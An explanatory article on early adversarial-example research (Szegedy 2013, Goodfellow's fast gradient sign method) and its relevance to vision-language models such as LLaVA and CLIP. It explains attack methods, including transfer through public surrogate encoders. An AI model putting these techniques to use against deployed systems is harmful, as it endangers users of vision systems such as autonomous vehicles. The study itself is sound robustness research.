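# Early research on adversarial examples and what it means for multimodal AI models

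## Classifiers, gradients and vision-language models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine learning model misreads it, while its true content stays the same. The standard illustration is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the photograph to GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network from Google, which labelled it "panda". They then moved each pixel value up or down by 0.007, following a pattern they had computed from the network's internal numbers. The picture looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, compared with 57.7% for "panda" on the original, according to the caption in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists that reprints the images.

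A change of 0.007 is about one of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file, but slightly too small for the file to record. In *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow explains that the team altered the 32-bit numbers inside the program and that the 8-bit version of the picture stays exactly the same, so anyone who saved the "gibbon" in the usual way would get the original panda picture back. The example therefore demonstrates a property of the network's arithmetic, but would be useless as an attack. Later work often allows changes of eight levels (written 8/255), which a file can hold.

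Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had coined the term the year before. The subject grew quickly. Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021), in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, counted over 3,000 papers since their earlier survey, which covered work up to 2018. Part of the interest is practical. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, cite perturbed images that made autonomous vehicles swerve into lanes of opposing traffic and made classifiers mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. Chatbots now accept images too, and they use some of the same components as the classifiers of 2014.

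### From pixels to a label

A program represents an image as a list of numbers. A grey image has one number per pixel, usually between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and a colour image has three. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, is therefore a list of 150,528 numbers, or a single point x in a space of 150,528 dimensions.

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns one label from a fixed list. For ImageNet, the usual test collection of photographs, the list has 1,000 labels. The layers of the network first turn x into one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for panda, gibbon and ostrich become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the classifier returns "panda", the label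 with the largest number. Researchers call these numbers probabilities, or confidence. Predictions made with 99% confidence are not necessarily right 99% of the time, and the panda image misclassified as a gibbon shows that a confident prediction can be wrong.

The loss measures how wrong the output is. For classifiers, it is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. GoogLeNet assigned "panda" 57.7% on the clean photograph, a loss of 0.55. After the perturbation, it assigned "panda" at most 0.7%, which raised the loss to about 5 or more.

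Goodfellow and colleagues write the loss as J(θ, x, y), where y is the correct label and θ stands for the weights, the millions of adjustable numbers in the network's layers. During training, engineers hold the images fixed and calculate how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. This list of rates is the weight gradient, which the engineers use to adjust every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker holds the weights fixed and does the same calculation for the pixels, which gives the input gradient, with one rate for each pixel value. If the rate for a pixel is 3, brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.03, and darkening it by 0.01 lowers the loss by about the same amount.

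Backpropagation, which works backwards through the layers from the loss, computes the weight and input gradients with similar amounts of computation, so anyone equipped to train a network can also attack it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which produced the image misclassified as a gibbon, takes a single step using only the signs of the input gradient.

### What counts as an adversarial example

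Let x be an image that f classifies correctly, and let r be the perturbation, a list with one change for each pixel value. The altered image x + r is an adversarial example if

- f(x + r) differs from f(x),
- the size of r is at most ε, the perturbation budget, and
- the true class of x + r is still the true class of x.

The altered image must also remain a valid one, with every value between 0 and 1.

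A computer can check every part of the definition except the true class, which is a matter of human judgement. The budget replaces that judgement, since nobody needs to check the image if ε is small enough. How small that is depends on the images. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues allowed changes of 0.25, a quarter of the whole brightness range, on the grounds that each pixel there represents "ink" or "no ink" and that people can still read the digits easily. Akhtar and colleagues also give a broader definition without a budget, in which people need only accept that the altered image deserves its original label. This definition includes conspicuous patches stuck onto a scene. Most of the literature, including the early papers, uses the narrower definition with a budget.

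Two common measures of a perturbation's size are the L2 norm and the L-infinity norm. The L2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one value. Suppose one perturbation changes every pixel in a four-pixel grey image by 0.03, and another changes only one pixel, by 0.06. Both have an L2 norm of 0.06, but the first has an L-infinity norm of 0.03 and the second has one of 0.06. An L-infinity budget of 0.05 would therefore allow the first and rule out the second.

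The L-infinity and L2 norms can give very different values for the same change to an image. If all 150,528 values of a colour image change by 8/255, the L-infinity norm is 0.03 and the L2 norm is about 12, whereas turning one grey pixel from black to white has an L2 norm of only 1. Figures from papers that use different norms therefore can't be compared directly. Szegedy and colleagues' figures are also scaled differently, because they divide the L2 norm by the square root of the number of pixels, which gives a typical change per pixel.

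Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, concede that none of these distances perfectly measures what people perceive as similar. Shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel can produce a large distance under either norm, though hardly anyone would notice the change.

Random noise is much weaker than an adversarial perturbation of the same size. Szegedy and colleagues added noise to MNIST digits with a standard deviation of 1, as wide as the entire brightness range, until the digits were hardly readable. The classifier still got 51% of them right. Perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06, computed against a particular network, brought that network's accuracy to zero. The pixel changes in an adversarial perturbation all raise the loss, while in random noise some raise it and others lower it, so their effects cancel out. Goodfellow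 and colleagues point out that the noise's expected total along any fixed direction is zero.

Adversarial examples also differ from ordinary errors, such as those made by one of the digit networks in the 2013 study, which mislabelled 1.54% of unaltered test images. An adversarial example is made by altering an image the network classifies correctly, so a classifier's accuracy on unaltered images gives little indication of how well it will withstand attack.

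Goodfellow and colleagues call inputs that belong to no class "rubbish class" examples. They gave a digit classifier 10,000 images of random noise. For 98.35% of them, the network assigned more than 50% confidence to some digit, with an average confidence of 92.8% on these mistakes, and it labelled 45.3% of the false positives as fives. They attribute this defect to the same cause as adversarial examples, but the noise images are not adversarial examples themselves, because they have no true digit for a perturbation to preserve. Carlini and Wagner make the same distinction for audio. If a phone obeys a recording as a command but people hear no speech in it, the recording is not strictly an adversarial example, because it does not resemble the original input.

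### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model's architecture and weights and can compute the input gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither. Akhtar and colleagues divide black-box attackers into those who can query the model and learn from its answers, and those who get no feedback.

An attacker who gets no feedback from the target usually works with a surrogate model, either a public network or one the attacker has trained to do the same task. The attacker computes the perturbation with a white-box attack on the surrogate, then tries the resulting image on the target. If the target also gets it wrong, the perturbation has transferred. Goodfellow lists the belief that an attacker needs access to the model as a popular myth about adversarial examples. Transfer matters a great deal for commercial systems because outsiders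 do not have their weights.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a wrong answer that the attacker chose in advance. The panda attack was untargeted: the perturbation raised the loss for "panda", and the model happened to classify the result as "gibbon". Targeted attacks are harder, but the difficulty depends on the target. Turning a panda into another furry animal is presumably easier than turning it into a lorry. Carlini and Wagner therefore report three results for each attack: for a random target class, for the easiest one and for the hardest. Readers need to know how researchers chose the targets to interpret a targeted attack's success rate.

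### How a vision-language model reads an image

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. Vo's textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) divides the typical design into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that connects them. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, an open model that is one of the simplest examples of this design.

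The image encoder first cuts the picture into square patches. In LLaVA these are 14 pixels on a side, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 256 patches. The encoder turns each patch into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, and its layers update each embedding using information from the others. A connecting layer then multiplies each embedding by a matrix W to give it the same length as the language model's word embeddings. The language model, which in LLaVA is an open model named Vicuna, receives these "visual tokens" in one sequence with the tokens of the user's question. It writes its answer one token at a time, using a softmax over the whole vocabulary to compute the probabilities for each next token.

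A vision-language model's loss, like a classifier's, is the negative logarithm of a probability, in this case the probability of a whole answer, computed token by token. Backpropagation can pass through every operation between the pixels and that probability, so someone with the weights can compute the input gradient, which measures how each pixel affects the probability of a given sentence.

A wrong answer is harder to define for multimodal models than for classifiers. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, observe that a classifier chooses from a fixed set of labels while these models produce open-ended text, so attackers have to define their goal in terms of meaning. Showing that f(x + r) differs from f(x) is no longer enough, because two different sentences can both describe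 a photograph correctly. A person or another model has to judge whether the answer is wrong.

Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages, keeping the image encoder frozen in both. They first adjusted only the matrix W, on 595,000 pairs of images and captions, and then adjusted W and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers. LLaVA's encoder is therefore identical to one that anybody can download, so an attacker needs no surrogate for that part of the model. *Combating Textual Noise and Redundancy* (2026) notes that the successor, LLaVA-1.5, replaced the matrix with a small two-layer network. The general approach is still in use. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) built 210 models by combining 70 encoders with three language models, again with the encoder frozen in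 the first stage of training.

### CLIP and cosine similarity

LLaVA's encoder comes from CLIP, a family of models that OpenAI trained on 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying text. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes the training. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which are trained together from scratch. Each training step takes a batch of N image-text pairs and computes an embedding for every image and every text. Of the N × N possible pairings of an image with a text, N are real. Training raises the similarity between the embeddings in the real pairs and lowers it in the others. Radford and colleagues used a batch size of 32,768, which gives over a billion possible pairings per step.

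The loss is the average of two classifier losses. For each image, a softmax runs over all the texts in the batch, with the image's own text as the correct "class". For each text, another softmax runs over all the images.

CLIP measures the similarity of two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them. It first scales every embedding to length 1. It then multiplies the two embeddings entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives 1 for embeddings that point the same way and 0 for embeddings at right angles. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, and their cosine is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96. Cosine similarity makes sense for CLIP because it is what training adjusts. Both encoders end in a projection to the same number of dimensions, and because scaling discards length, only direction can indicate how well a picture matches its description. The same sum would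 be meaningless for two encoders trained in separate projects, even if their embeddings had the same number of entries.

Before the softmax, CLIP multiplies the cosines by a factor learned in training, which Radford and colleagues capped at 100. At that cap, if one text's cosine is 0.1 higher than another's, its probability is about 22,000 times as high. A modest rotation of the image embedding can be enough to change which description has the highest probability.

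CLIP also works as a classifier without further training. The user embeds the name of each class as text and picks the class whose embedding has the highest cosine with the image's. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP, used this way, matched the ImageNet accuracy of the original ResNet-50, an image classifier, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images ResNet-50 was trained on. The definition of an adversarial example still applies, with f now a comparison of embeddings. An attacker can also target the embedding itself.

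CLIP's training compares one summary embedding per image with one per text, whereas the vision-language model LLaVA passes its language model the embeddings of separate image patches, taken from around the encoder's last layer. A perturbation that moves the summary embedding towards a caption's embedding will probably change the patch embeddings too, but CLIP's training loss does not require them to move together.

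SigLIP, a relative of CLIP, replaces the softmax used in CLIP's training with a function that scores each pairing separately. Its successor, SigLIP 2, is a common choice of encoder. Most multimodal models still use an encoder from an earlier, separate training run, according to *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026). But the Chinese model Kimi K3's encoder was trained from scratch together with its language model, and recent models from Google's Gemma team and Thinking Machines Lab have no encoder and feed pixel patches straight into the main network. In the paper's controlled comparison, encoders trained from scratch did as well as pretrained ones for the same total compute. If developers act on that result, fewer models will be built on the same pretrained encoders, and attackers who rely on public encoders as surrogates may have more trouble finding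 good ones.

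## What the 2013 study found

Researchers were attacking classifiers long before the term "adversarial examples" was in use. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, traces the work back to studies of spam filters in 2004. These filters were linear, meaning that they gave each word a weight and added up the weights of the words in an email to decide whether it was spam. A spammer could evade the filter by misspelling the words weighted most heavily toward spam and adding words common in legitimate mail, and people could still read the message. By 2010 researchers were working on ways to spread the weights more evenly, so that a spammer would have to change more words.

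Nonlinear classifiers seemed safer than linear ones at first. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive attack on a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files succeeded for only 0.025% of the files. But Biggio and Roli point out that this attack was suited to linear classifiers. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), a 2013 conference paper later posted online, described a stronger attack. It used the input gradient to lower a classifier's score for "malicious" in small steps, while keeping the altered input within a maximum distance of the original.

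Biggio and colleagues used this method to alter a handwritten 3 until a linear classifier classified it as a 7. They also disguised malicious PDF files, but only by adding keywords, because removing content can corrupt a file. Five to ten additions almost always got a file past a linear detector. Small neural networks were harder to evade because in many places their scores barely changed with the input, so the gradient didn't show which changes would help. The attack worked better with an added term that moved each file closer to known harmless ones. Attacks computed on surrogate classifiers trained on only 100 files worked nearly as well on the real targets.

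Szegedy and colleagues arrived at gradient-based perturbations independently. According to Biggio and Roli, the group was trying to interpret what deep networks had learned and looked for the smallest change to an image that would change a network's answer. They expected the background or the object's shape to change, but could hardly see any difference. Their attack was new in that it worked on much larger image networks, with changes almost too small to notice. They also tested whether perturbations transfer between networks with different designs and different training data, whereas the surrogates in the PDF experiments were the same type of classifier as the target.

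*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018) gives another reason the result surprised vision researchers. Many were coming to believe that the straight-line distance between two images' features in a deep network approximates how different the images look to people, but the study found pairs of images that looked the same and got different labels.

### Single units and random directions

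The 2013 paper first reports a finding about how networks store information, which has had less influence than its finding about perturbations. Each hidden layer turns an image x into a list of activations φ(x), one number per unit. To interpret a unit, researchers would collect the images that activated it most. If these all showed white flowers, they would conclude that the unit detects white flowers. In symbols, they picked the images with the largest ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩, where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. This product equals the activation of unit i.

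Szegedy and colleagues replaced eᵢ with a random direction v, which turns the product into a random weighted sum of all the units. They tried this on a network trained on MNIST digits and on AlexNet, the winner of the 2012 ImageNet competition, using images that neither network had trained on. The top images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as the top images for a single unit. For one random direction in the digit network, the top images were digits with a loop at the lower left. The team concluded that meaning lies in the whole space of activations and that single units have no special status.

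The researchers relied on how rows of pictures looked to them. In *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi objected that people are very good at finding a theme in random collections, and asked how much meaning they would see in an equally large random set of training images. The 2013 paper does not include this comparison.

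*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) counted the concepts that units detect instead of relying on visual impressions. It used images in which people had marked the locations of over a thousand concepts, such as objects, materials and colours. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the regions where it was most active overlapped enough with the regions marked for that concept. Bau, Zhou and colleagues then applied a random rotation to the 256 units of an AlexNet layer, so that each new "unit" was a mixture of the old ones, and the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. The next layer can undo the rotation, so no information is lost and the network classifies exactly as well as before. If single units were no more meaningful than random mixtures of them, the count should have stayed about the same.

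Other work supports this result. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that deleting single units reduces accuracy on particular classes more than deleting random directions does, although the difference in overall accuracy is small. This is probably because the activation function acts on each unit separately, which makes the units' own directions special, according to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022), rotation made units less interpretable in an image network called ResNet-50, but not in a version without the activation function. The 2013 claim was therefore too strong. Random directions may look meaningful, but single units match human concepts much more often. Features can still overlap across units, an arrangement called superposition, which some researchers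 have since linked to adversarial examples.

### Searching for the smallest perturbation

For the finding that made the paper famous, Szegedy and colleagues took an image x and a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest perturbation r that would make the network answer l. The task is to

- minimise ‖r‖₂, the L2 norm of r,
- subject to f(x + r) = l,
- and with every value of x + r between 0 and 1.

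A computer can't easily solve the problem in this form, because f returns only a label. Until the label flips, the output gives no sign of whether a change is heading the right way. The team therefore dropped the condition on the label and used the loss for l, which changes gradually. They minimised

c|r| + loss(x + r, l)

and still required valid pixel values. Because this is the loss for the wrong label l, the attacker lowers it.

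The constant c sets the weight given to the size of the perturbation. Suppose that a perturbation of size 1 would lower the loss from 5 to 0.5. At c = 10, the total with the perturbation is 10.5, which is worse than the 5 for leaving the image alone. At c = 1, the total is 1.5, so the change is worthwhile. A higher c gives a smaller perturbation, so the attacker wants the highest c at which the network still classifies the image as l. Szegedy and colleagues write that they searched for the "minimum" c, and Akhtar and Mian repeat this, but in their formula the smallest c would give the largest perturbation.

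Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, put the constant on the loss instead, where a minimum does make sense, and describe the line search that finds it. They start with a very small constant and double it until the attack succeeds. They then test the midpoint between a value that fails and one that succeeds, replace whichever one gave the same result, and repeat until the gap is negligible.

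For each value of the constant, the minimisation uses an algorithm called box-constrained L-BFGS. "Box-constrained" means that the algorithm keeps every pixel value within its limits throughout. Gradient descent uses only the slope at the current point, while Newton's method also uses the curvature, or how the slope changes, to set how far to move in each direction. But for an image of 150,528 values, the full table of curvatures has over 22 billion entries, so L-BFGS estimates the curvature from its last few steps by comparing how much the pixel values changed with how much the slope changed. Tabacof and Valle kept 15 such steps in memory.

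The method would find the smallest successful perturbation if the loss were convex, or bowl-shaped. But a neural network's loss has many separate dips, and the search can end in one that isn't the lowest. Smaller successful perturbations than those in the paper may therefore exist.

### How small the changes were

On AlexNet, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, a typical change of about 1.7 brightness levels out of 255. The paper shows a random selection of the altered photographs, all of which AlexNet labelled "ostrich". The team also attacked QuocNet, a network with about a billion weights that had learned from 10 million YouTube images without labels. They trained a classifier on its last layer to recognise cars, and slight changes to the images made it miss cars it had recognised before. Szegedy and colleagues report finding an adversarial example for every image they tried,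 on every network.

The study compared six models on MNIST by the average distortion needed to reduce their accuracy to zero. Three were linear models with no hidden layers, so each class's raw score was a weighted sum of the pixels. The most accurate linear model needed an average distortion of 0.062, similar to the 0.058 and 0.065 needed for two networks with two hidden layers. A classifier therefore does not have to be deep to have adversarial examples.

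The three linear models differed in weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. More weight decay raised the distortion an attacker needed from 0.062 to 0.1 and then 0.14, but it raised the error on unaltered test digits from 7.4% to 9.4% and then 20%. The sixth model, a classifier built on an autoencoder (a network that learns features by reconstructing its input), had a better trade-off than the linear models with more decay. An attacker needed a distortion of 0.086 to fool it, and its error on unaltered digits was only 1.9%.

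### How well the perturbations transferred

Szegedy and colleagues then tested every model on the digits they had altered to fool each of the others. The table shows the percentage of training digits that each model got wrong. The "100-100" network has two hidden layers of 100 units each, and "200-200" has two of 200.

| Images altered to fool | Linear, low decay | Linear, medium decay | Linear, high decay | 100-100 | 200-200 | Autoencoder | Average distortion |
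|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered) | 6.7 | 10 | 21.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Linear, low decay | 100 | 11.7 | 22.7 | 2 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 0.062 |
| Linear, medium decay | 87.1 | 100 | 35.2 | 35.9 | 27.3 | 9.8 | 0.1 |
| Linear, high decay | 71.9 | 76.2 | 100 | 48.1 | 47 | 34.4 | 0.14 |
| 100-100 | 28.9 | 13.7 | 21.1 | 100 | 6.6 | 2 | 0.058 |
| 200-200 | 38.2 | 14 | 23.8 | 20.3 | 100 | 2.7 | 0.065 |
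| Autoencoder | 23.4 | 16 | 24.8 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 100 | 0.086 |
| Random noise | 5.0 | 10.1 | 18.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Random noise | 15.6 | 11.3 | 22.7 | 5 | 4.3 | 3.1 | 0.3 |

Transfer at the minimal distortion was weak. Perturbations made for the 100-100 network fooled the 200-200 network on only 6.6% of digits, and those made for the 200-200 network fooled the 100-100 network on 20.3%. The highest figures come from the linear models with more decay, whose perturbations were also the largest, so we can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of perturbation size from this table. Some of the figures also overstate the effect of the attack. The high-decay linear model got 22.7% of digits wrong under one attack, but it got 21.2% wrong without any. Still, noise at 0.1 caused no errors in the two deeper networks, and even noise at 0.3 caused errors on only about 5% of digits.

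Networks might share errors simply because they were trained on the same digits. To test this, the team split the 60,000 training digits into two halves and trained a 100-100 network on each. They altered test digits to fool the first network, then showed them to the second, which got 5.9% wrong. The second network got 2.1% of unaltered test digits wrong and 2.4% of digits with equally strong noise, so very little of the effect transferred.

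The team then enlarged the same perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1, keeping their direction. That is an increase of two-thirds, though the paper gives it as 40%. The error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise of the same size. For transfer the other way between the networks, the error rate rose from 8.2% to 27%. The enlarged perturbations caused errors on 96% to 98% of digits when transferred between two networks of different designs trained on the same half of the data. Different training data therefore made transfer harder but did not prevent it.

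The weak transfer at minimal size is partly a result of the search method, which looks for an image that the first network only just classifies as l. Another network's decision boundary may lie in a slightly different place. Biggio and colleagues had instead looked for inputs that would be misclassified with high confidence, arguing that a defender could block a barely successful attack by slightly adjusting the decision threshold. All these transfer figures also come from small digit models, and they count any wrong label as a success, even if it is not the attacker's chosen label l.

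Szegedy and colleagues thought shared errors might be useful in training. They kept a pool of adversarial examples, continually replaced some with new ones, and mixed the pool into the training set of a network with two hidden layers of 100 units each. Its test error fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% using weight decay alone and about 1.3% using dropout, a method that randomly switches off units during training. The improvement appeared only when they also perturbed the activations of the hidden layers. They measured these error rates on ordinary digits and give no figure for how well the network resisted new attacks.

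### Layer-by-layer bounds

The team also calculated how strongly a network could magnify a small change. A function φ has a Lipschitz bound L if

‖φ(x) − φ(x + r)‖ ≤ L‖r‖

for every x and r, which means that its output never moves more than L times as far as its input. In a typical layer, the network multiplies the input by a matrix W, adds a constant and sets negative results to zero. Adding a constant doesn't affect distances, and setting negative numbers to zero can't increase them. The layer's bound is therefore the largest factor by which W stretches any vector, known as its largest singular value. Multiplying the bounds of all the layers gives one for the whole network.

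For AlexNet, Szegedy and colleagues obtained bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three that follow. These multiply to about 790,000, leaving aside the network's normalisation layers. This large product doesn't show that any adversarial example exists. It is only an upper bound, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, because the direction that one layer stretches most may be one that the next layer shrinks. Suppose a layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a bound of 10, so the product is 100, yet the two together leave every input unchanged and the true factor is 1. The bound also covers every possible input, as Shalizi complains in his notes, including images that look like nothing at all, so it reveals little about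 how the network behaves near a real photograph.

A small bound, by contrast, rules out adversarial examples below a certain size. For example, a classifier might answer "yes" when its score is above zero. If the score is 2 and the bound is 1, no perturbation with an L2 norm below 2 can bring the score down to zero. With a bound of 790,000, the same score would rule out only perturbations with a norm below about 0.0000025.

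Szegedy and colleagues suggested penalising large bounds during training, and researchers have since built networks whose overall bound is 1 by design. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled such a network to two billion weights. On ImageNet, the model was guaranteed to classify 22.4% of images correctly under any perturbation with an L2 norm of up to 1, but this lowered its accuracy on unaltered images considerably, to 41%. A second model, trained for a limit of 0.14, had 57% accuracy and a guarantee for 41.2% of images. AlexNet's average distortion in 2013 corresponds to an L2 norm of about 2.5 for an image of 150,528 values, which is larger than either guarantee covers.

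### Rare but everywhere

Szegedy and colleagues offered a tentative explanation for how a network could classify new images well and still have an adversarial example next to nearly every one of them. They suggested that adversarial inputs might be extremely rare but "dense", like the rational numbers. There is a fraction between any two real numbers, yet a number drawn at random from an interval has zero chance of being a fraction. Similarly, adversarial images might lie in tiny pockets close to every ordinary image, so a search could always find one even though a test set would almost never include one. The researchers added that they did not have a deep understanding of how often such inputs appear.

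*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) turns the analogy into a toy classifier that has to tell positive numbers from negative ones. It gets every irrational number right and every rational number wrong. It makes no mistakes on numbers drawn at random, but there is a misclassified number arbitrarily close to each of them. The example shows that the idea is consistent, but Tanay and Griffin object that nobody had explained why training would produce a rule like this one.

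The analogy with the rational numbers can't be literally right. A network's scores change continuously, as its Lipschitz bounds imply, so every image that it clearly misclassifies has a small region of other misclassified images around it, whereas every neighbourhood of a rational number also contains irrational numbers. Tabacof and Valle tested how isolated adversarial images are by adding random noise to them. They needed noise considerably stronger than the adversarial perturbation to escape the wrong label completely, especially on ImageNet. The adversarial images were clearly not isolated points, although the original images were even more stable under noise.

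Random noise can also fail to produce adversarial examples even when they don't lie in pockets. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) considers an image close to a flat boundary, with everything on the far side misclassified. An attacker moves the image straight towards the boundary. Random noise spreads its length over all directions, and in 150,528 dimensions only about 1/388 of that length typically points towards or away from the boundary. Noise ten times as long as the shortest successful perturbation therefore covers less than 3% of the distance to the boundary. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) shows that, for linear classifiers, the gap between resistance to noise and resistance to attack grows with the square root of the number of dimensions.

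Real networks behave much as this picture predicts. Sutton and colleagues found adversarial examples for 94.2% of the ImageNet images they tested on ResNet-50. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each vulnerable image, up to ten times as large as the adversarial one, and the network misclassified only 2.5% of the images under any of them. A boundary that passes close to most images is enough to explain why attacks succeed when random noise rarely causes errors, without any pockets. Goodfellow and colleagues had already argued in 2014 that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear.

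## Linearity and the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues thought adversarial examples arise because a network's output changes almost linearly with the pixel values, and an image has so many pixels that tiny effects add up to a large one. They rejected earlier explanations based on the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, perhaps combined with overfitting.

### Many small changes add up

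The argument begins with a linear model, whose score w·x is a weighted sum of the input values. Adding a perturbation r changes the score by

w·r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

whatever the image shows. If no value may change by more than ε, the attacker gets the largest increase by adding ε where the weight is positive and subtracting ε where it is negative. Each value then contributes ε|wᵢ|. The total is ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the L1 norm, the sum of the sizes of the weights. For n inputs with an average weight size of m, this comes to εmn. The budget ε stays the same however many pixels the image has, but the change in the score grows with n.

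A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With weights of size 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, changing each value moves the score by only 0.0003, but together the changes move it by about 47. That is a large shift for a logit, since a gap of 5 between two logits already makes one class about 150 times as probable as the other. If the attacker chose the signs at random, most of the contributions would cancel, and the score would typically shift by about 0.12 (one standard deviation, εm√n).

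A linear model responds to whatever lines up with its weights, even if another pattern in the image is far stronger. Goodfellow and colleagues call this "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding messages in ordinary pictures. They add that a sensible classifier should ignore changes smaller than an image file can record, because such changes carry no information about the scene.

### From a linear score to one gradient step

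Although deep networks are nonlinear, engineers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. The common ReLU unit sets negative numbers to zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. A maxout unit computes several weighted sums and outputs the largest. Older sigmoid units have an S-shaped response that flattens at both ends, so engineers tune networks to keep these units in the steep, fairly straight middle. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore expected that the best attack on a linear model would also work on a deep network.

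To carry the attack over, they replaced the network's loss with its straight-line approximation around the image:

J(θ, x + r, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + g·r

where g is the input gradient, ∇ₓJ(θ, x, y). The gradient now takes the place of the weights, so the perturbation that raises the approximate loss most within the budget is

r = ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes each pixel value by ε in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. Suppose the gradient for three pixel values is 3, −0.5 and 0.1, and ε is 0.01. FGSM raises the first value by 0.01, lowers the second by 0.01 and raises the third by 0.01, for a predicted increase in the loss of 0.03 + 0.005 + 0.001 = 0.036. The third value changes as much as the first, although it contributes only a thirtieth as much to the increase, because an L-infinity limit applies to each value separately. An L2 limit applies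 to all the changes combined, so the best step is proportional to the gradient.

FGSM needs only one gradient per image, whereas the L-BFGS search of 2013 needed many. In a targeted version, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss for the desired wrong label and subtracts its sign instead of adding it.

### Logistic regression, where FGSM is exact

For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM gives exactly the most damaging perturbation within the budget. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the model's score be w·x + b. The ordinary loss is softplus(−y(w·x + b)), where softplus(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ). The attacker wants to lower the score if y is +1 and raise it if y is −1, so the best perturbation is r = −yε sign(w). This gives a worst-case loss of

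softplus(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))

The 2014 paper prints a slightly different formula, softplus(y(ε‖w‖₁ − w·x − b)), which is correct only for y = +1. For an image with y = −1, a score of −2 and ε‖w‖₁ = 3, the loss is 0.13 without an attack and 1.31 in the worst case, but the printed formula gives 0.007, as if the attack had helped the classifier. The paper also gives the sign of the gradient as −sign(w), which is also correct only for y = +1. These slips don't affect the attacks on networks, because backpropagation computes the gradient from the actual label.

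Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell MNIST 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of the digits. When FGSM changed each pixel by up to 0.25, the error rate rose to 99%. FGSM added the same perturbation to every 3 and its negative to every 7, because the perturbation depends only on the model's weights and the label.

### Results on small networks

The team then attacked several other models, mostly using all ten MNIST digits. The softmax classifier in the table below is linear, with no hidden layers. CIFAR-10 contains 32×32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes.

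| Model | Data | Budget | Error under attack | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Twelve maxout networks, averaged | MNIST | 0.25 | 91.1% | not given |
| Generative model (MP-DBM) | MNIST | 0.25 | 97.5% | not given |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

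The budgets are large, and a change of 0.25 is plainly visible on a digit. The team had first rescaled the CIFAR-10 images to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the 0.1 used there is not a fraction of the brightness range. The 2014 paper uses the panda demonstration as its evidence that FGSM works with invisible changes to photographs, and the paper gives no error rate for ImageNet.

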